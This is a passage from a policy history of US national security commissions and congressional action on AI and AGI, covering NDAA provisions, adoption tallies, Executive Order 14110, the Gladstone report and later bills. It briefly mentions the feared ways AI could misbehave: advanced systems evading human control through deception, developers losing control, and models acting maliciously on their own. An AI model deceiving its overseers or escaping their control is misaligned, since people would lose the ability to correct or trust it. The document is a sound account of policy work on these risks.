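Congress enacted the fiscal 2021 act on 1 January 2021, over Trump's veto and two months before the commission's final report. Much of what the commission got into law therefore came from its interim work. The table lists the main provisions on subjects where the commission had given advice. Other groups also asked for some of them, particularly the research resource and the science directorate.

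| Law | Section | What Congress enacted |
|---|---|---|
| NDAA, fiscal 2021 | 233 | A board of advisers for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's main AI office |
| | 235 | An assessment of the Pentagon's ability to buy ethically and responsibly developed AI |
| | 236 | Permission for a steering committee on emerging technology |
| | 246 | Training for the personnel staff who recruit technical workers |
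| | 247 | A trial of electronic portfolios for judging technical applicants |
| | 5106 | A task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, with shared computing power and data |
| NDAA, fiscal 2022 | 226 | A review of possible military uses of AI, with performance measures |
| | 228 | Courses on emerging technology for senior leaders |
| | 232 | A trial of shared data repositories for developing military AI |
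| | 247 | Reports and briefings to Congress on the commission's Pentagon recommendations |
| CHIPS and Science Act, 2022 | 10381 | A technology directorate inside the National Science Foundation |

Most of these provisions require a review, a plan, a course or a trial. The directorate is a bigger change, but the commission had wanted a separate National Technology Foundation.

Section 247 of the fiscal 2022 act addresses the risk that advice is filed and ignored. According to a summary by AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the secretary of defense must report each year on which of the commission's recommendations the department intends to carry out, with timelines and resources for those and reasons for rejecting the others. He can reject every recommendation, but his reasons go to the committees that write his department's budget and policy.

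The commission's larger proposals failed. It wanted a Digital Service Academy to train civilian technologists for government, along with a reserve corps of technical workers, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. Congress has not founded the academy. The commissioners also called for a technology council led from the White House and a technology adviser to the president in their October 2020 interim report. Congress did not create the council, and neither Trump nor Joe Biden set one up in the form proposed.

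The recommendation on research funding fell even further short. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* recommended doubling non-defence spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. The Computing Research Association's *Computing Research Policy Blog* publicised the request to university departments and laboratories, which would have received much of the money, but spending stayed at a few billion dollars a year.

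The armed services committees could not have put these proposals into effect alone, because the appropriations committees decide on research money, other committees handle civilian universities, and presidents usually resist being told how to organise their own staff. By contrast, a trial of electronic portfolios at the Pentagon needed no other committee's consent and cost very little.

### The steering committee on emerging technology

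The commission's proposal for a steering committee shows how much a recommendation can change and still count as enacted. The commissioners believed that the Pentagon lacked a senior forum to compare foreign technology with the department's own plans and then move money. In March 2020 they proposed a committee led jointly by the deputy secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the principal deputy director of national intelligence. The last of these would bring in the intelligence agencies, which track what other countries are building.

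In the text on Bill Sponsor, a website that tracks legislation, the idea appears as section 241 of the House bill, next to sections on AI training for personnel staff and workspaces for employees awaiting security clearance. It became section 236 of the final act, in the subtitle reproduced in AGORA's *FY2021 NDAA, Division A, Title II, Subtitle C*.

The final wording says that the secretary of defense "may" establish the committee, which left the secretary free not to. *DOD*, a summary on the website GreaterWrong, correctly describes this as permission, but the American Institute of Physics reported in *FY21 NDAA Enacted* that Congress had directed the department to set the committee up. If specialists in science policy can read "may" as an order, the bill's sponsors probably lost little credit over the change.

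Congress specified that the committee would include the deputy secretary, the vice chairman and several undersecretaries. It was to write a strategy covering organisation, new military capabilities and investment in technology, assess emerging threats, and recommend changes to the Defense Planning Guidance, the secretary's instructions to the armed services on what their budgets should achieve. Those recommendations could have given the committee real influence, because a service that ignores the guidance risks losing money in the next budget. All of the committee's advice went to the secretary. Its authority was to end on 1 October 2024.

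The enacted version did not give the intelligence agencies an equal role. A later amendment text, summarised by AGORA, makes the director of national intelligence a joint founder and recipient of advice, and puts the principal deputy director on the committee. This is close to the commission's original design.

The committee appears not to have published any strategy or recommendations in its own name. Kathleen Hicks, deputy secretary from 2021 to 2025, ran much of her work on new technology through a separate Innovation Steering Group, chaired by the undersecretary for research and engineering. She did not need section 236 for that, since a deputy secretary can call senior officials to a meeting without a statute. Section 236 had a real effect only if it made officials do something they would otherwise have neglected, and there is no public evidence that it did.

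### The Cyberspace Solarium Commission

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in section 1652 of the fiscal 2019 act and named it after a planning exercise that President Eisenhower ordered in 1953. Four of its 14 members were sitting legislators. Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher co-chaired it, and the other two were Senator Ben Sasse and Representative James Langevin. The remaining ten members were senior executive-branch officials and outside experts.

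The Cyberspace Solarium Commission published 82 recommendations in March 2020. Langevin, a member of the commission, chaired the House Armed Services subcommittee responsible for cyber policy at the time, so he could help write its proposals and then put them into the draft bill. Congress enacted 25 of the recommendations that year, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. One was a national cyber director in the White House, created by section 1752 of the fiscal 2021 National Defense Authorization Act. Others included an assessment of whether Cyber Command had enough forces and a joint cyber planning office in the Department of Homeland Security.

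The AI commission had no sitting legislators and depended on members of Congress to promote its recommendations. Stefanik continued to do so, and Langevin joined her. In 2021 they secured nearly a dozen amendments based on those recommendations in the House Armed Services Committee's fiscal 2022 defense authorization bill, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Secure Several AI Commission Recommendations In HASC's FY '22 NDAA*.

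Having legislators as members did not help the Solarium commission with every proposal. The commission wanted each chamber to create a single cyber committee, because many existing committees share the subject, but Congress did not do so. A new committee would have taken jurisdiction from chairs who had spent years acquiring it, and King and Gallagher had no power to make them give it up. Congress also did not pass the national data security and privacy law that the commission requested.

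### The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology

The biotechnology commission also had legislators among its members, and Congress placed it in the legislative branch. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover that branch, so nobody could use it to obtain the commission's records the way EPIC had obtained the AI commission's. The commission's proposals also did not need clearance from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

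Section 1091 of the fiscal 2022 act created the commission, which began work in March 2022 and had two years to deliver a final report, according to Kris Yotam's wiki's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*. The report came in April 2025, a year late. By then, Congress had already enacted several of the commission's May 2024 proposals in the fiscal 2025 defence act, according to NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024). The law also kept the commission running for 18 months after its final report, so it still had staff while Congress wrote the fiscal 2026 bill and started on the next one.

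In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, chaired by Senator Todd Young, asked for at least $15 billion over five years. Members of Congress soon introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act in both chambers to coordinate federal work on biotechnology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*. Representatives Chrissy Houlahan and Pete Sessions later introduced a bill to create an investment fund inside the Treasury, and another to require a defence biotechnology strategy.

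The defence bill moved faster. *U.S. Warfighter Wins Big with Increased Access to Biotechnology*, from Chrissy Houlahan's office, lists the biotechnology provisions that the House Armed Services Committee approved. In July 2025 the Senate intelligence committee put other biotechnology provisions into its own authorisation bill, as NSCEB (2025) reported. Section 246 of the final defence act requires the Pentagon to report on the security implications of emerging biotechnology, propose improvements to its biotechnology strategy and weigh the benefits of a research competition, according to the Association of American Universities' *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*.

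The act's funding tables also authorised an extra $157 million for a biology laboratory at the Naval Research Laboratory, which the commission listed among its gains (NSCEB). *Biotechnology in the FY 2026 NDAA*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS) at the Pentagon's National Defense University, found that the act reflected the commission's sense of urgency.

The BIOSECURE Act was the provision that affected private companies most. It bars federal agencies, and recipients of federal grants and loans, from using equipment or services from certain foreign biotechnology suppliers, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *BIOSECURE Act Included in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The House approved the compromise defence bill containing it by 312 votes to 112 on 10 December 2025. Dependence on Chinese suppliers was one of the commission's main concerns, but BIOSECURE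 predated the commission's final report, which gave the bill's supporters another argument for it. Members of Congress had introduced the bill in January 2024, and the House had passed an earlier version that September.

### How the counts work

Most public tallies of how many recommendations Congress adopted come from people with an interest in a high number. The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* took its figure for the fiscal 2021 act from Tara Rigler, the AI commission's former spokesperson. The figure for the next year's act comes from With Honor, which had lobbied for the provisions it counted. Neither source gives the number of recommendations that failed, so readers cannot calculate a success rate from either figure.

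The cyberspace commission's record is much better. According to MeriTalk, a site on government technology, it began publishing yearly assessments in 2021, with categories ranging from implemented, nearing implementation and on track to limited progress and significant barriers. CSC 2.0, a project that continues the commission's work, later took over the series. *Cyberspace Solarium Commission Report* (Edwards, 2022) reported one edition, and CSC 2.0 continued the count in its *2024 Annual Report on Implementation* (2024) and *2025 Annual Report on Implementation* (2025). The biotechnology commission publishes its own numbers in a newsletter (NSCEB, 2026).

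| What the count covers | Result | Who counted | Treatment of partial adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI commission, fiscal 2021 act | 19 recommendations | Its former spokesperson, in The Batch | Not stated |
| AI commission, fiscal 2022 act | 7 "priorities" | With Honor | Not stated |
| Cyberspace commission, fiscal 2021 act | 25 recommendations | Reported by The Record | Not stated |
| Cyberspace commission, August 2021 | 22% of 82 implemented | The commission, in MeriTalk | Separate categories |
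| Cyberspace commission, 2022 | 30.5% fully implemented | Its successor project, in Edwards | Separate categories |
| Cyberspace commission, 2024 | 48% implemented; about 80% with those nearing it | CSC 2.0 | Separate categories |
| Cyberspace commission, 2025 | About 35% fully implemented; 69% with those nearing it | CSC 2.0 | Separate categories |
| Biotechnology commission, June 2026 | 36 recommendations | NSCEB | Action in either chamber is enough |

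The biotechnology commission's figure of 36 counts recommendations that have received "bipartisan legislative action in either the House or the Senate", a low bar because a recommendation can meet it without becoming law. The newsletter separately counts 29 free-standing bipartisan bills, which is a measure of interest among members, who can introduce as many bills as they like.

A reported adoption rate can depend heavily on whether partial adoption counts. The *Future of Defense Task Force Implementation Report* (2023), from Seth Moulton's office, assessed the 55 recommendations of a House task force that Moulton had led. It rated 14 as fully or nearly fully implemented, 34 as partly implemented or started, and 7 as stalled or facing serious barriers. The adoption rate is therefore 25 per cent, or 87 per cent if the middle group is included. Moulton published the count for each group, unlike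 the AI commission's supporters.

The cyberspace series also shows that progress can reverse. Between the 2024 and 2025 reports, the share of recommendations rated as implemented fell from 48 to about 35 per cent (from roughly 39 recommendations to 29). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), the think tank that publishes the assessments, warned that the country's ability to protect itself was stalling and, in some areas, slipping. During 2025 the Trump administration had cut staff at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which carries out much of the commission's programme. The cuts weakened the results without any need for Congress to repeal a law, so a count of recommendations enacted into law would not show the decline.

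These totals do not weight recommendations by importance. In a count of enacted provisions, the optional steering committee counts as much as the national cyber director, who has a statutory office, a staff and a position close to the president. The Solarium assessments come closest to measuring what happened after enactment, but people committed to the commission's programme make the judgements, and an outside auditor might be stricter about what counts as "nearing implementation".

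### Did the commissions change the law?

Many people in Washington assume that politicians appoint commissions to avoid decisions. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions*, an earlier version of Straus's guide, records complaints that commissions cost too much, take hard choices away from Congress and produce findings that are "mostly ignored". Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, tested whether that view holds for national security commissions.

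Tama's dataset, *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (2013), treats each commission as one case and has a response rate of 79 per cent. For his book he also interviewed officials and studied commissions on terrorism in detail. In *The Impact of National Security Commissions*, Tama (2012) argued that a commission has a kind of political credibility that ordinary advisers lack, and that this credibility can start a reform. He predicted that commissions would have more influence if they were formed in response to a crisis, established by the executive branch, or given a narrow mandate.

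In *Terrorism and National Security Reform*, Tama concluded that commissions can really change policy, especially after a crisis. One of his cases is the Silberman-Robb commission, which President George W. Bush appointed after American intelligence wrongly reported that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. It recommended creating a national security service inside the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). Tama reports that the FBI's director opposed the idea and that Justice Department officials disagreed about another of the commission's proposals. Bush endorsed both within months. This is good evidence of influence, because the agencies had not wanted the changes and would have been unlikely to propose them. In a review, Vishwanathan (2012) judged that the book successfully challenged the conventional view.

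The main difficulty is that governments don't create commissions at random. After a disaster, Congress and the president want to change something whether or not a commission exists. A president who appoints a commission may already favour what it will recommend, and a narrow mandate often means people already agree on the problem. All three of Tama's conditions could therefore be signs that reform was coming anyway. Comparing commissions with one another can't fully solve this, because nobody can observe the same crisis without its commission.

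The AI commission met none of the three conditions. No disaster prompted it, Congress created it, and its mandate covered nearly everything about AI and security. The commissioners wrote in their draft report that innovation would need "strong leadership" without a war or terrorist attack to force it. By Tama's reasoning, the commission should have had little effect, and this was true of its largest proposals. It had more success with small changes to the Pentagon, for which it had legislative text ready and a sponsor on the right committee.

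The 25 recommendations from the cyberspace commission also got into the fiscal 2021 act without the help of a crisis. Both chambers had passed the compromise bill by 11 December 2020, two days before news broke of the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian intelligence entered several federal agencies through a software update. The hack may have made members more willing to override Trump's veto, but the recommendations were already in the bill.

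A simpler explanation is that commissions recommend what Congress already wants. Stefanik proposed the AI commission and then sponsored its recommendations. Langevin had campaigned for a White House cyber office for about a decade before he helped the Solarium commission recommend one. Young and other legislators on the biotechnology commission could vote on its advice in Congress. Legislators who choose the commissioners or serve alongside them can probably predict what they will recommend. Even so, a commission's support may help a member with a long-standing proposal. Langevin's cyber office became law only after a bipartisan commission had endorsed it.

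The objection is weaker for the small provisions. Members of Congress are unlikely to have long wanted electronic portfolios for job applicants at the Pentagon. Somebody had to find out how the department recruited programmers, identify a fault and draft a remedy, and the commission had the staff to do it. The commission probably changed the law on questions like that, where members had no settled opinion and no other committee had a claim to jurisdiction.

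## 2023 and 2024: the first advice on AGI

In 2021, the AI commission described AGI as decades away. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and over the next two years a president, a State Department contractor, four senators and a commission on China all gave advice on AGI or on systems that might lead to it. The contractor asked Congress to license the companies that build the most capable models, while the China commission asked it to pay for a race to build AGI first.

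### Executive Order 14110

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order instructs federal agencies and needs no vote in Congress, but the next president can revoke it. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) does not define AGI. Its main safety rules apply to "dual-use foundation models", which are large, broadly trained models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security. The order gives three examples: helping non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws for cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception, which is one of the main fears about AGI.

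Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence, to require companies developing these models to tell the government about their training plans and security against theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something harmful. Owners of very large computing clusters had to disclose their location and computing power. Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the model reporting requirement covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

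The order also commissioned advice, most of it for the president. The secretary of homeland security had 180 days to report to him on whether AI could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to recommend how to regulate models that could. The secretary of commerce had 270 days to report to him on models whose weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are freely available. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine were to study AI and biosecurity for the secretary of defense and several White House officials. Biden did not name any committee of Congress as a recipient of these three reports.

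Congress received the order itself because one part of it relied on emergency economic powers, and a president who uses those powers must notify Congress. That part was meant to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. The notice, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, presents the order as a further step in an emergency over foreign cyberattacks that President Barack Obama had declared in 2015. Biden did not use the notice to ask Congress for a law.

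Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in the U.S. Code. In a second order, published in the Federal Register (2025), he told his advisers to review all agency policies, regulations and other actions under the revoked order. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule for AI developers in September 2024 but had not finished it. The companies' duty to report therefore ended after less than 15 months. A president could still use the Defense Production Act to restore the duty, but no statute required this.

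### The Gladstone report

The State Department commissioned its study from Gladstone AI in the autumn of 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out. GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction* describes Gladstone as a four-person firm founded the previous year to write such reports and brief officials on AI safety. The resulting action plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), appeared on 11 March 2024.

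The plan's first page carries a disclaimer that the contents are the authors' responsibility and do not reflect the views of the department or the government. The company later advertised it as the first plan on advanced AI safety that the US government had commissioned. Both statements are accurate, but a reader who saw only the second could easily mistake a contractor's proposals for official policy.

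Harris and colleagues worked for 13 months and spoke to more than 200 people, including officials in the United States, Britain and Canada, security experts, staff at cloud companies, and formal and informal contacts at the leading AI companies. Conversations like these are useful for learning what insiders fear, especially insiders who cannot speak publicly, but they are poor evidence of how likely the feared events are, because people who worry about AI may be more willing to talk about it. Harris and colleagues acknowledged that some of their recommendations might be flawed and needed checking by specialists.

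They defined AGI as a system that can outperform people "across all economic and strategically relevant domains", including by making long-term plans that would work in the real world. They saw two main dangers. Somebody could steal an advanced system and use it as a weapon, or its developers could lose control of it. They thought competition between companies made both dangers worse by rewarding speed over safety.

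Most of the early steps were for the executive branch. It would set interim safety rules, control the supply of advanced chips and create an observatory to follow developments in the field. The requests to Congress concerned the longer term, four years and beyond:

- a regulatory agency, the Frontier AI Systems Administration, with power to make rules and license the development and deployment of AI
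- a law on civil and criminal liability for harm that AI causes, covering everyone from chip suppliers to users
- emergency powers to respond to fast-moving AI incidents

To show how strict the rules should be, the paper used the "breakout timeline", the time somebody would need to train, from scratch, a system equal to the best that exists. Its example regime aimed to keep that time at 18 months for a model equivalent to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, even under worst-case assumptions. The figure should depend on how much warning the government needs. If officials need a year to prepare for a hostile state or group with such a system, controls that delay it by only six months are too weak.

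Critics focused on limits on computing power. One reader commenting on Mowshowitz's *On the Gladstone Report* expected chip companies to lobby against any limit, because it could make models less useful and new chip factories harder to justify. The reader also expected them to ask how anyone knows that a given number of operations makes a model dangerous. This is a fair question, and the plan's executive summary leaves regulators to answer it by setting and updating their own thresholds. But a regulator who waits for a demonstrated danger before choosing a threshold may act too late, which is why the plan calls for a wide margin of safety.

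In June 2024, Gladstone AI (2024) took the proposals directly to Congress in a short guide drawn from the 280-page plan, and asked members to explore licensing, liability and protection for whistleblowers. Congress has neither created the agency nor passed the liability law.

### The Senate roadmap

Four senators were working on their own advice at the same time. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, formed a working group with Martin Heinrich, a fellow Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Nobody outside the Senate commissioned them. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) describes their preparation, which included nine forums with outside participants in the autumn of 2023 and the first classified briefing for all senators devoted solely to AI. The ninth forum, on 6 December, dealt with national security.

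The Senate AI Working Group published its 31-page *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* on 15 May 2024. The senators noted that experts do not agree on what AGI means or how to tell whether a system has reached it. They encouraged the relevant committees to define AGI with the help of experts, assess how likely it is and how great its risks would be, and then develop a policy framework. They set no deadline and did not choose a committee to go first.

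The senators attached no bill. In *Bipartisan Senate AI Roadmap Released*, Fechner, Shapanka and Klein (2024) contrast this with Europe's approach and note that the group did not contemplate a comprehensive AI law. According to Akin Gump's *Senate AI Working Group Releases Long-Anticipated Roadmap for AI Policy*, the working group left legislation to the committees responsible for each subject and urged them to agree on key definitions. The group did make a firm request for $32 billion a year for non-defence AI, reviving the AI commission's target.

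The roadmap also asked the executive branch to give Congress the results of its AI studies "in a timely fashion and on an ongoing basis". This request would have covered the reports Biden had ordered for himself the previous autumn, but it did not require the executive branch to share them.

A month later *Turning Vision into Action* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, proposed ways to carry out the roadmap, beginning with AGI and the testing of advanced systems. In July the Senate Commerce Committee approved several AI bills, including one to write the government's AI Safety Institute into law, but the full Senate did not vote on that bill before the Congress ended. As majority leader, Schumer largely controlled the Senate's schedule, so the roadmap had a better-placed sponsor than most advice gets. But neither he nor his colleagues had decided what the law on AGI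 should be.

### The October 2024 memorandum

Executive Order 14110 had also required White House officials to draft a national security memorandum on AI, a presidential directive to the agencies that deal with defence, intelligence and foreign affairs. Biden issued the memorandum on 24 October 2024, with a classified annex. The public text is *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024).

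The memorandum refers to frontier AI models, meaning general-purpose systems close to the best available, and predicts that such systems will become more powerful and more general. It does not mention AGI by name. It gave much of the testing to the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* reports that Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's director, had said it concentrated on advanced AI, especially frontier models.

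The institute had 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models before their public release, if the companies agreed. It would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with making biological or chemical weapons, carry out malicious actions on its own, or automate the development of other models with the same abilities. The National Security Agency, which collects electronic intelligence and protects government networks, would run classified tests for cyber threats, and the Department of Energy would run classified tests for nuclear and radiological risks. The department had to finish an initial evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model.

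All the main findings were to go to the president:

| Report | Author | Due after | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings from safety tests of frontier models | AI Safety Institute | 270 days, then yearly | The president |
| Nuclear and radiological risks of each model tested | Department of Energy | 270 days, then yearly | The president |
| What each agency had done under the memorandum | Seven departments and agencies | 270 days, then yearly for at least five years | The president |
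| Shared AI systems for national security | A group of the agencies' chief AI officers | 365 days, then yearly for at least five years | The national security adviser |

Biden did not order a report to Congress. He told several departments to consider whether they needed new legal authority to invest in AI. That might have led to a legislative proposal, but he did not ask for one. Members of Congress could read the public memorandum and ask for the test results, but the president's staff could have refused to provide them, because no law entitled a committee to the results.

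Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum. By then only two of its fixed deadlines had passed, both for setting up working groups. The first reports to the president were due in July 2025, six months into the next administration. The memorandum also states that it carries out part of Executive Order 14110, so it fell within Trump's review of everything done under that order.

### A "Manhattan Project" for AGI

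The law required only the last of the five pieces of advice to go to Congress. It came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in section 1238 of the fiscal 2001 defence authorisation act. Each of the four party leaders in Congress chooses three of its 12 members. Unlike the temporary commissions on AI, cyberspace and biotechnology, it is permanent. Every year it reports to Congress on how trade and economic ties with China affect national security, and it recommends legislation.

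On 19 November 2024 the commission made 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress should establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as MeriTalk reported. The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as people "across all cognitive domains" and that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

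The commission specifically asked Congress to give the executive branch authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and money to pay for them. It also asked Congress to order the secretary of defense to give the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the highest priority in defence purchasing, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before any others. The commission did not propose an amount, so an appropriator who liked the idea would have had no figure to put in a spending bill.

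The evidence for such an expensive request was weak. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the commission describing the United States and China as "neck and neck", with the leader depending on the technology. That judgement covers critical technologies in general. It does not show that China has a crash programme to build AGI, or that a government project would build it sooner than the American companies already trying.

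Critics also argued that a race would leave less time to make the systems safe. Gladstone had warned eight months earlier that countries might start an AGI arms race, raising the risk of war and of accidents on a global scale. If that was right, the commission's programme could bring about the danger Gladstone wanted to prevent. The comparison with the atomic bomb is also weak because the wartime government owned that project and could keep it largely secret, whereas private companies build AI and sell it around the world.

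Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, defended the proposal. He argued from history that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. This is a good reason to care about who leads in AI, but it doesn't answer the objection about safety, because a country may gain nothing from being first to build a system it cannot control.

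The Decoder attributed the push to Congress in its headline, but the commission can only advise, and Congress did not set up the programme. In February 2025 two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, discussed the report with Axios (2025), which observed that the new administration and Congress wanted to compete with China and did not intend to regulate AI much. The commission's goal fitted those aims better than Gladstone's licensing agency did, but members of Congress would still have had to find the money for it.

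### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

On 19 December 2024, five senators introduced the bill that came closest to acting on the warnings. They were Republicans Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrats Jack Reed and Maggie Hassan, and independent Angus King. They had published a framework for it earlier that year. The bill dealt only with extreme threats to national security, according to *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Hassan's office.

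The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill, would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed under secretary with national-security experience. The office would have overseen models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, if they were general-purpose or designed for work in biology, chemistry, nuclear technology or cybersecurity.

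Before releasing such a model, a developer would run an evaluation designed by the office and send in the results. FedScoop called this evaluation a "take-home test". It would compare what the same person could do with and without the model's help. The under secretary could then open a review and would have 90 days to finish it. If the developer had not done enough to reduce the risk, the under secretary could prohibit the release. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the secretary of commerce.

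Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to ten years. Companies that broke other rules faced fines of up to $1 million a day. The rules also required developers to protect their models from theft, owners of large data centres to register them, and sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing to check the identity of foreign customers. The bill authorised $50 million for the office.

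Congress would have received much more information than Biden's order or memorandum gave it. The under secretary would have had to report every year on how many models the office had reviewed and the results, and at least every two years on new and unforeseen risks from advanced AI. The secretary of commerce would have had to recommend any needed changes to the definition of a covered model at least every two years, which would have partly answered the complaint that a fixed number of operations is a crude measure of danger.

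These powers had limits that matter for AGI. The office could require tests only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, so it could not require them for loss of control. The under secretary could ban a developer from releasing a dangerous model outside the company, but not from using it internally. The bill did not expressly forbid a company to release a model during the 90-day review, though the secretary could have set a timetable by regulation.

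The bill is hard to trace to any one piece of advice. Its findings cite the AI commission, several departments and a Senate hearing from September 2023, but don't name any of the five documents. Gladstone had asked for an agency that could license advanced AI, and the sponsors proposed a narrower version, an office that could block a release. The bill's threshold is its clearest link to Biden's order.

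The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee, and FYI's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* lists no action after its introduction. The bill expired, along with all other unpassed bills, when that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* lists it as defunct. Romney, who had not sought re-election, left the Senate the same day.

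The sponsors had also missed that year's defence bill. The Senate gave final approval to the fiscal 2025 NDAA on 18 December, the day before they introduced their own bill, and Biden signed it on 23 December. Its provisions on AI security were much more modest:

- Congress declared that AI should not weaken the safeguards on nuclear weapons, including the rule that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use them.
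- The intelligence section of the act directed the National Security Agency to establish an AI Security Center to help protect AI systems from attack and promote their secure use in national-security work. The agency already had a centre of that name, so the act mainly gave it a basis in statute.
- The Pentagon had to begin the annual reports on lethal autonomous weapons.

These three provisions dealt with the government's own weapons, networks and agencies, which the defence and intelligence committees could handle largely on their own. None of them set rules for AGI or let the government stop a company from releasing a model.

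### Why so little became law

Nobody was required to respond to the advice of 2023 and 2024. Congress had made the secretary of defense answer the AI commission's recommendations, but it passed no similar requirement for this advice. Biden's order and memorandum assigned work to agencies and made no requests of Congress. The State Department had paid for Gladstone's plan but did not have to adopt it or explain why not. The China commission had a legal duty to advise Congress, but no committee had to reply.

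The disagreement over what AGI means was a practical problem for anyone drafting a law. The China commission's definition covers a system that equals people at every mental task, while Gladstone's requires a system to outperform people, but only in areas that matter to the economy or to strategy. A company facing fines or prison needs to know which rule applies before it trains a model. Romney and his colleagues avoided the problem by counting the operations used in training, which a company can measure. But a better training method may produce an equally dangerous model with fewer operations, and the rule would not cover that model until Congress lowered the threshold.

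Jurisdiction was probably a bigger obstacle. Reed chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee when he co-sponsored the bill, and King was a member, as *King, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan “Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), from King's office, noted. Their positions helped little because a bill to regulate commercial AI belongs to the Commerce Committee. Gladstone's plan would also have needed the judiciary committees, for the liability law, and the China commission's programme would have needed the appropriators. The AI commission had drafted smaller proposals that one committee could handle alone, but nobody in 2023 or 2024 drafted such a measure on AGI.

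Members who wanted to act also had contradictory advice. A senator persuaded by Gladstone would want the power to slow companies down, while one persuaded by the China commission would want to help them go faster. A member could support both, for instance by backing research funding and mandatory tests before release, but would then have to win over people who distrust one or the other.

The change of administration ended the executive branch's part of the work. Republicans also won the Senate majority, so Schumer lost control of the schedule and Reed lost his chairmanship. These changes do not explain why Congress had done so little before January 2025, while Biden was still president and Schumer still led the Senate. The working group spent the autumn of 2023 holding forums and published its roadmap less than eight months before the Congress ended, and Romney's group did not introduce a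 bill with real powers until 15 days before the end.

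## 2025: Congress orders a Pentagon report on AGI

President Trump signed the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 (Public Law 119-60) on 18 December 2025. Section 1535 requires the Pentagon to form a committee of its most senior officials, plan for advanced AI, including AGI, and report to Congress by 31 January 2027. The section doesn't regulate any company or provide any money, which made it much easier to pass than the regulation or funding that advisers had unsuccessfully asked Congress for in 2024.

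### From a Senate bill to the defence act

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee's cybersecurity subcommittee in 2025. A year earlier he had helped write the Senate roadmap that urged committees to define AGI and assess its risks. On 31 July 2025 he introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a short bill that attempted both. It defined AGI as systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks". It also ordered the secretary of defense to create an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee to study how close AGI was, what adversaries were doing and how the Pentagon should adopt it.

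The idea probably predates S. 2604. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its defence bill on 9 July, according to Akin's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills*, three weeks before Rounds introduced S. 2604. Section 1626 of the defence bill already provided for a steering committee. Senators often introduce a free-standing version of something in a larger bill, because it gives outside groups a text to endorse and keeps the idea alive if negotiators drop the section. PolicySoup's *S. 2604 (119th) Bill Overview*, a page on a bill-tracking site, shows no progress after the Senate referred S. 2604 to the Armed Services Committee. The idea advanced through the defence bill instead.

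The House took up AGI later. The cyber subcommittee's June 2025 draft, in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 3838*, had sections on generative AI and AI security but none on AGI. In late August Representative John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chaired the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, offered a 13-page amendment, the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025). It became section 235 of the defence bill that the House passed on 10 September. The House seems to have edited it little, since the U.S. House's *Streamlining Procurement for Effective Execution and Delivery and National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) still contains the amendment's phrase "Department of Defense adopt plans", presumably a slip for "adoption plans".

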